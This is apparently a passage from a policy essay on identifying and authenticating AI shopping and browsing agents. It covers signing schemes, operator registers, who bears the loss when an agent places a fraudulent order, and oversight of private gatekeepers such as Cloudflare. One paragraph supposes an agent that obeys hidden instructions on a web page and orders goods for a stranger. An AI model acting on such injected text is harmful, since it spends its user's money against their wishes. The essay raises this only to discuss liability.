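| Receiver | Signed visits or messages refused (*b*) | Unsigned ones refused (*d*) | Extra admissions from signing, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail provider that refuses all unauthenticated mail | 5% | 100% | 95 |
| Site that accepts signed agents and detects others well | 5% | 70% | 65 |
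| Site that accepts signed agents and detects others badly | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| Site that wants no agents and detects them well | 100% | 70% | −30 |

Perplexity was in roughly the last position at Amazon. Better detection would never make signing worthwhile in that position, because *d* cannot exceed 100%. A gatekeeper that wants agents to identify themselves therefore has to let some of them in.

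One way to do that is what *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls an agent channel, a separate entrance with simpler pages and higher request limits. The paper warned in January 2025 that encouraging agents to use such channels could be time-sensitive, because agents still struggled with pages made for people but might soon learn to use them. Agents have since largely learned to do so. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) date the change to late 2025 and describe agents that work through browsers where the user is already logged in, which gives them access to most of what the user can reach.

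A site that cannot spot such an agent may punish its user. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban anyone who experimented with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, agent software that people can run themselves. Email has no close equivalent, because Gmail applies its rules to the sending domain.

### Fewer operators, and different interests

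Agent standards could spread faster than email standards because fewer organisations have to act. More than 450,000 of the million most popular domains now have a DMARC record, while a handful of companies run the best-known agents. If OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta signed every request their agents made, sites could recognise a large share of agent traffic almost at once. DHS had a similar advantage because only 99 agencies had to act.

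Everyone who runs an agent on their own computer is also an operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warned that if services demanded identifiers, these people would need an easy way to get one. Otherwise they would be locked out or have to use a company's agent. The paper offers Let's Encrypt as a model, which automated the creation of the certificates websites need for HTTPS. Web Bot Auth expects an operator to have a web address where it can publish a key. That is a small task for a company, but an odd thing to ask of someone who wants help with shopping.

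On the receiving side, millions of sites would have to check signatures, but Cloudflare can check them for more than a fifth of domains by changing its own systems. In this respect the web resembles email, where a change at Gmail affects a huge number of inboxes. However, many large sites, such as Amazon, make their own decisions.

The companies that do the filtering also serve different people. Gmail filters mail for the person who receives it, so its own users suffer when it blocks something they want. Cloudflare filters requests for the website, and its mistakes hurt the agent's user, who may not be Cloudflare's customer. A shop that loses a sale this way has some reason to complain, but a magazine funded by advertising may be glad that the agent was blocked.

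Email authentication was also an easier problem. A company that sends newsletters for a thousand businesses can sign each newsletter with the client's domain, and DMARC then connects the message to the client. A shared agent normally signs with its operator's domain, whoever the user is, so the operator is like a telephone carrier vouching for customers nobody else can see. An email is only meant to be read, but an agent's request may spend money, so the shop also needs to know what the user allowed.

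### One fraudulent order

Suppose 100,000 people use the agent at agent.example. One of them has a stolen card number and tells the agent to buy boots for €190 as a guest at shop.example and have them delivered to an empty flat. Three weeks later the cardholder notices the payment, and the bank takes the money back from the shop.

| Scheme | Whom the shop can identify | Who could identify the thief | Evidence |
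|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent name and IP address | Perhaps a hosting company | The operator, if the shop can find it | A name that anyone can copy and an address that others share |
| Web Bot Auth | The domain agent.example | The operator, from its account records | A signature, which covers the order itself only if the agent signed a digest of it |
| Cloudflare's register | The listed operator, and at best one account | The operator | The same signature and the register entry |
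| Visa's or Mastercard's register | The registered agent, and perhaps the cardholder | The operator | A signed payment request |
| Anonymous token | Nobody | Nobody, from the token alone | Proof that someone vouched for the visitor |
| Signed delegation | The agent and a user's account | The company that checked the user's login | A signed record of what the user allowed |

Under the usual card rules, the shop would probably bear the loss whichever scheme it used. Better identification gives the shop somebody to pursue but does not return the €190. The consumer identified through the card networks' link may even be the victim, whose card the thief used.

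*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes the signed delegation in the last row. The user's identity provider, such as Google, confirms who the user is, and the user signs a credential that names the agent and limits what it may do. The shop can check all this before it accepts the order. But the design allows an email account to serve as the user's only identity, and a thief can open one under any name.

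Banks deal with this problem by checking their customers' identities. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares those checks to thin identity, its term for tying every action of an AI to a human principal. If agent.example had to check its users as a bank does, the thief would need a false or stolen identity document, but the other 99,999 users would have to hand over their documents too. South and colleagues add that an identity provider could track which services each person's agent visits, so a system meant to catch thieves could become a single point of surveillance.

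A less intrusive option is to identify the session. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat with it. The shop could report the instance that placed the order, and the operator could shut that instance down without telling the shop who the user was. The identifiers could also link agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a scammer's agent creates several others through different companies to make fraudulent phone calls. Each new agent's identifier points back to the first, so police with a warrant can follow the links to the user.

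Chan and colleagues concede that police might find the same person through internet address records with more effort, and that a scammer could run agents that carry no identifiers. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but that no deployed standard verifies several steps in a row. According to South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group, such as colleagues in a chat channel.

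Now suppose the user is honest, but the agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and orders the boots for a stranger. The signature is valid, the account is real, and every record points to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on identifiers could lead to false accusations, and that investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive.

Clearing the user would require showing what the agent read and what the user had asked for. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready shops are for agents, points out that payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision behind it. When the agent decides to buy, it may hold the only record of the terms it saw. Google's Agent Payments Protocol covers part of the gap. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), it records the user's authorisation in a signed mandate tied to the contents of the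 transaction. A mandate for "boots in size 42, up to €150" would show that an order for €190 broke the user's terms, but a mandate for any boots at all would not show that a €140 order was for the wrong pair.

The law might still hold the honest user responsible. South and colleagues explain that under the American doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what an agent does if an outsider could reasonably believe the agent had permission. The doctrine developed for human agents, and how it applies to software is uncertain. The shop's claim would presumably be weaker if it could easily have checked a limit on the agent's authority. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, if the parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to escape the effect of an error that the procedure would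 have caught.

The shop could also try to recover the money from the operator. South and colleagues cite a decision that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. But that chatbot spoke for the airline that ran it, while the boots agent was working for its user. Arbel and colleagues propose a special company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems, that could hold property and be sued in its own name. The shop could then sue the company even if no person was at fault, though it could collect only what the company owned.

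Insurance might be simpler. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that developers and users would be less careful if an agent's actions were easy to reverse, and suggests making users pay a premium or part of each loss. If an operator's premium rose with its disputed orders, it would have a reason to check new accounts more carefully. None of these arrangements has much of a track record yet, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

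### Who checks the enforcers

The operator in the example answers to courts and customers, at least in principle. It's harder to say whom Cloudflare answers to if it responds to the fraud by removing agent.example from its register, cutting off 99,999 honest users.

The legal study *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) examines a closely related arrangement, in which public agencies require large American companies to police other businesses. For example, the FTC makes Facebook watch app developers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) makes banks watch debt collectors. No agency ordered Google to police bulk mail or Cloudflare to police agents, so both are further from public control than the companies Van Loo studied.

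Such a company's main sanction is to stop doing business with the offender. Van Loo notes that this sanction is narrower than those available to a regulator and does little harm to an offender with plenty of other customers. It can ruin an offender that has no alternative, so a refusal by Gmail matters much more than a refusal by a small mail host.

Van Loo also points out that an auditor depends on fees from the company it audits and may go easy on it. A large company that polices its own suppliers avoids this problem because the suppliers need its business. The agent schemes differ in the same way. Telephone carriers earn money from the callers they vouch for, and many vouched for almost anyone. An Anchor in the PACT system would face a similar temptation because it would vouch for its own subscribers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites'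 privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others.

By this measure, Cloudflare's register looks fairly sound, because websites pay for its bot protection and want it to work. But Cloudflare also sells tools to agent developers, and it asks applicants to describe what their bots do. Van Loo warns that a company can learn a lot about potential rivals by policing them, and mentions Amazon's reputation for studying outside suppliers before replacing them.

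Courts offer little help to a company that a private enforcer has wronged. The American laws that require government agencies to consult the public and open their files do not apply to private companies. Van Loo reports that courts have declined to treat even an electricity company with a monopoly as part of the state. An operator that Cloudflare removed would probably also fail if it argued that Cloudflare was part of the state.

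Customers can discipline a company by leaving, but only if they can see what it does and have an alternative. When Cloudflare refuses an agent, the agent's operator sees the refusal but cannot switch networks, because the website chose Cloudflare. The website's owner could switch but may never learn which honest agents Cloudflare refused.

### The case for platform rules, and the case against

Platforms act quickly. Microsoft began enforcing its email rule about a month after announcing it, while the FCC is still rewriting its attestation levels five years after its first deadline. Platforms also see attacks as they happen and have the staff to respond. Van Loo notes that Facebook hired thousands of reviewers at a time when the FTC had 1,100 employees in total. A platform can also refuse a request immediately, without having to prove anything in court.

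Van Loo's most persuasive point is that legislators may never pay for enough inspectors to watch thousands of small companies, so the practical choice may be between imperfect private policing and none. AI agents are close to that situation now, because the main AI disclosure laws do not require an agent to identify itself to an ordinary website's server, and the IETF has not finished its standard.

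A company that can demand identification can also demand other things. Google added a limit on complaints, Cloudflare added conditions about copying pages, and Amazon kept the right to refuse any agent for any reason. The people who had to comply had little or no say in these terms.

Pattison and colleagues make the fullest case for those people. They argue that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, just as they can choose their own browser. A site can reasonably stop a subscriber from lending a password to a friend, since the friend might otherwise have paid. They reply that an agent would never have been a customer. That is true of the software but not of the company behind it, which may earn fees from the user and take over the attention that the site was selling to advertisers. One of the six authors works at Imbue, an AI company, and the others are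 academics.

Pattison and colleagues would allow a restriction only if it serves a legitimate aim, no milder measure would work, and its harms do not outweigh its benefits. Some sites told them that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times the traffic of a person. Under this test, such a site could limit an agent's requests but not ban all agents. A site could also keep agents out of a support group meant for people if it gave good reasons. Protecting advertising would probably not justify a restriction, because users can already block ads. Cloudflare's default ban on agents on pages with ads would therefore be in doubt. Small publishers might find that hard to accept, and Pattison and colleagues admit they have no complete plan for how such publishers would earn a living.

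A bad rule can also become hard to abandon. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. Any network can falsely claim to have a route to another, but a network gains little by leaving the protocol until many others do.

On balance, platforms have a good claim to decide how to check signatures and stop attacks, which they understand better than anyone. Their claim is much weaker when they set conditions about advertising, content or competing agents, because they have no special expertise there and often have money at stake.

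### Remedies

The easiest improvement is to publish exact criteria. Bot operators cannot know what request rate Cloudflare considers "reasonable", whereas Google gives bulk email senders a specific limit of 0.3% on complaints. A published request limit would still serve its purpose if scrapers stayed just under it, as companies sometimes object they would. That concern is a good reason to keep detection methods secret, but not the limits themselves.

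An open register should also show refusals (at least the total for each reason), how long decisions took, and how the company's own agents fared, so that outsiders could look for favouritism. It would also help if operators could take their records from one register to another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares reputation systems to restaurant reviews, which a restaurant cannot move from Yelp to Google. If other registers accepted a signed record of good behaviour from Cloudflare, a small operator could avoid starting again with each one.

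When a site blocks an agent, it should tell the agent and its user, and explain why. Pattison and colleagues argue that the FTC could already treat some secret blocking as deceptive, for example when a service sells subscriptions that appear to give full access but secretly blocks subscribers' agents. Such enforcement would do less for people who visit free sites. Fake prices shown to suspected bots are harder to address, because a warning would defeat their purpose. Sites could at least agree never to show these prices to an agent with a valid signature, which would also give honest operators another reason to sign.

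Independent appeals would help most when a company removes an operator that already has users. The EU's rules on website certificates offer a workable model, in which the company acts first and then answers to a public authority. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets people dispute removed posts and suspended accounts before certified outside bodies, although platforms don't have to accept the result. The Act probably doesn't cover a register of bots. Abusive operators would appeal too, so the appeals body might charge a fee and refund it to those who win. Reinstating an operator by mistake would be less dangerous than a similar mistake with certificates, because sites could limit the agent's requests in the meantime.

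Somebody also has to check whether the published rules match what happens. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, an article on immigration enforcement, describes how the skills that make private gatekeepers useful also help them evade public oversight, and proposes using other private parties to watch them. Researchers could, for example, send two agents that behave identically, one from a famous company and one from an unknown operator, and compare how often sites refuse them. The researchers would need legal protection, since the test might break the sites' terms.

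Competition law is a weaker tool than it may seem, at least in the United States. Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to rely on *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which the Supreme Court held that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. A narrower argument, that a change does nothing except exclude rivals, might work. The medical company C.R. Bard lost such a case after it redesigned its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. But a site that blocks agents can usually point to some security benefit.

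The FTC could not easily fill the gap by creating a general right of access for agents, because appeals courts have recently struck down several of its major rules. The remaining option is new legislation, and Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of one such bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026. Pattison and colleagues consider it very close to their own proposals.

Van Loo favours having a public agency inspect the private enforcers, and this seems the most promising form of legal oversight because companies could still act first. The CFPB has done this with credit reporting agencies. It found they were not properly checking the companies that sent them data, told the industry so, and reported improvements two years later. A public agency could examine a sample of refusals from the largest registers in the same way, but paperwork is easy to produce. In one FTC case, a company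 sent a telemarketer written warnings about misconduct, then explained that it was only covering itself "so nobody can say that I never told them lol". The agency would therefore have to test the decisions themselves.
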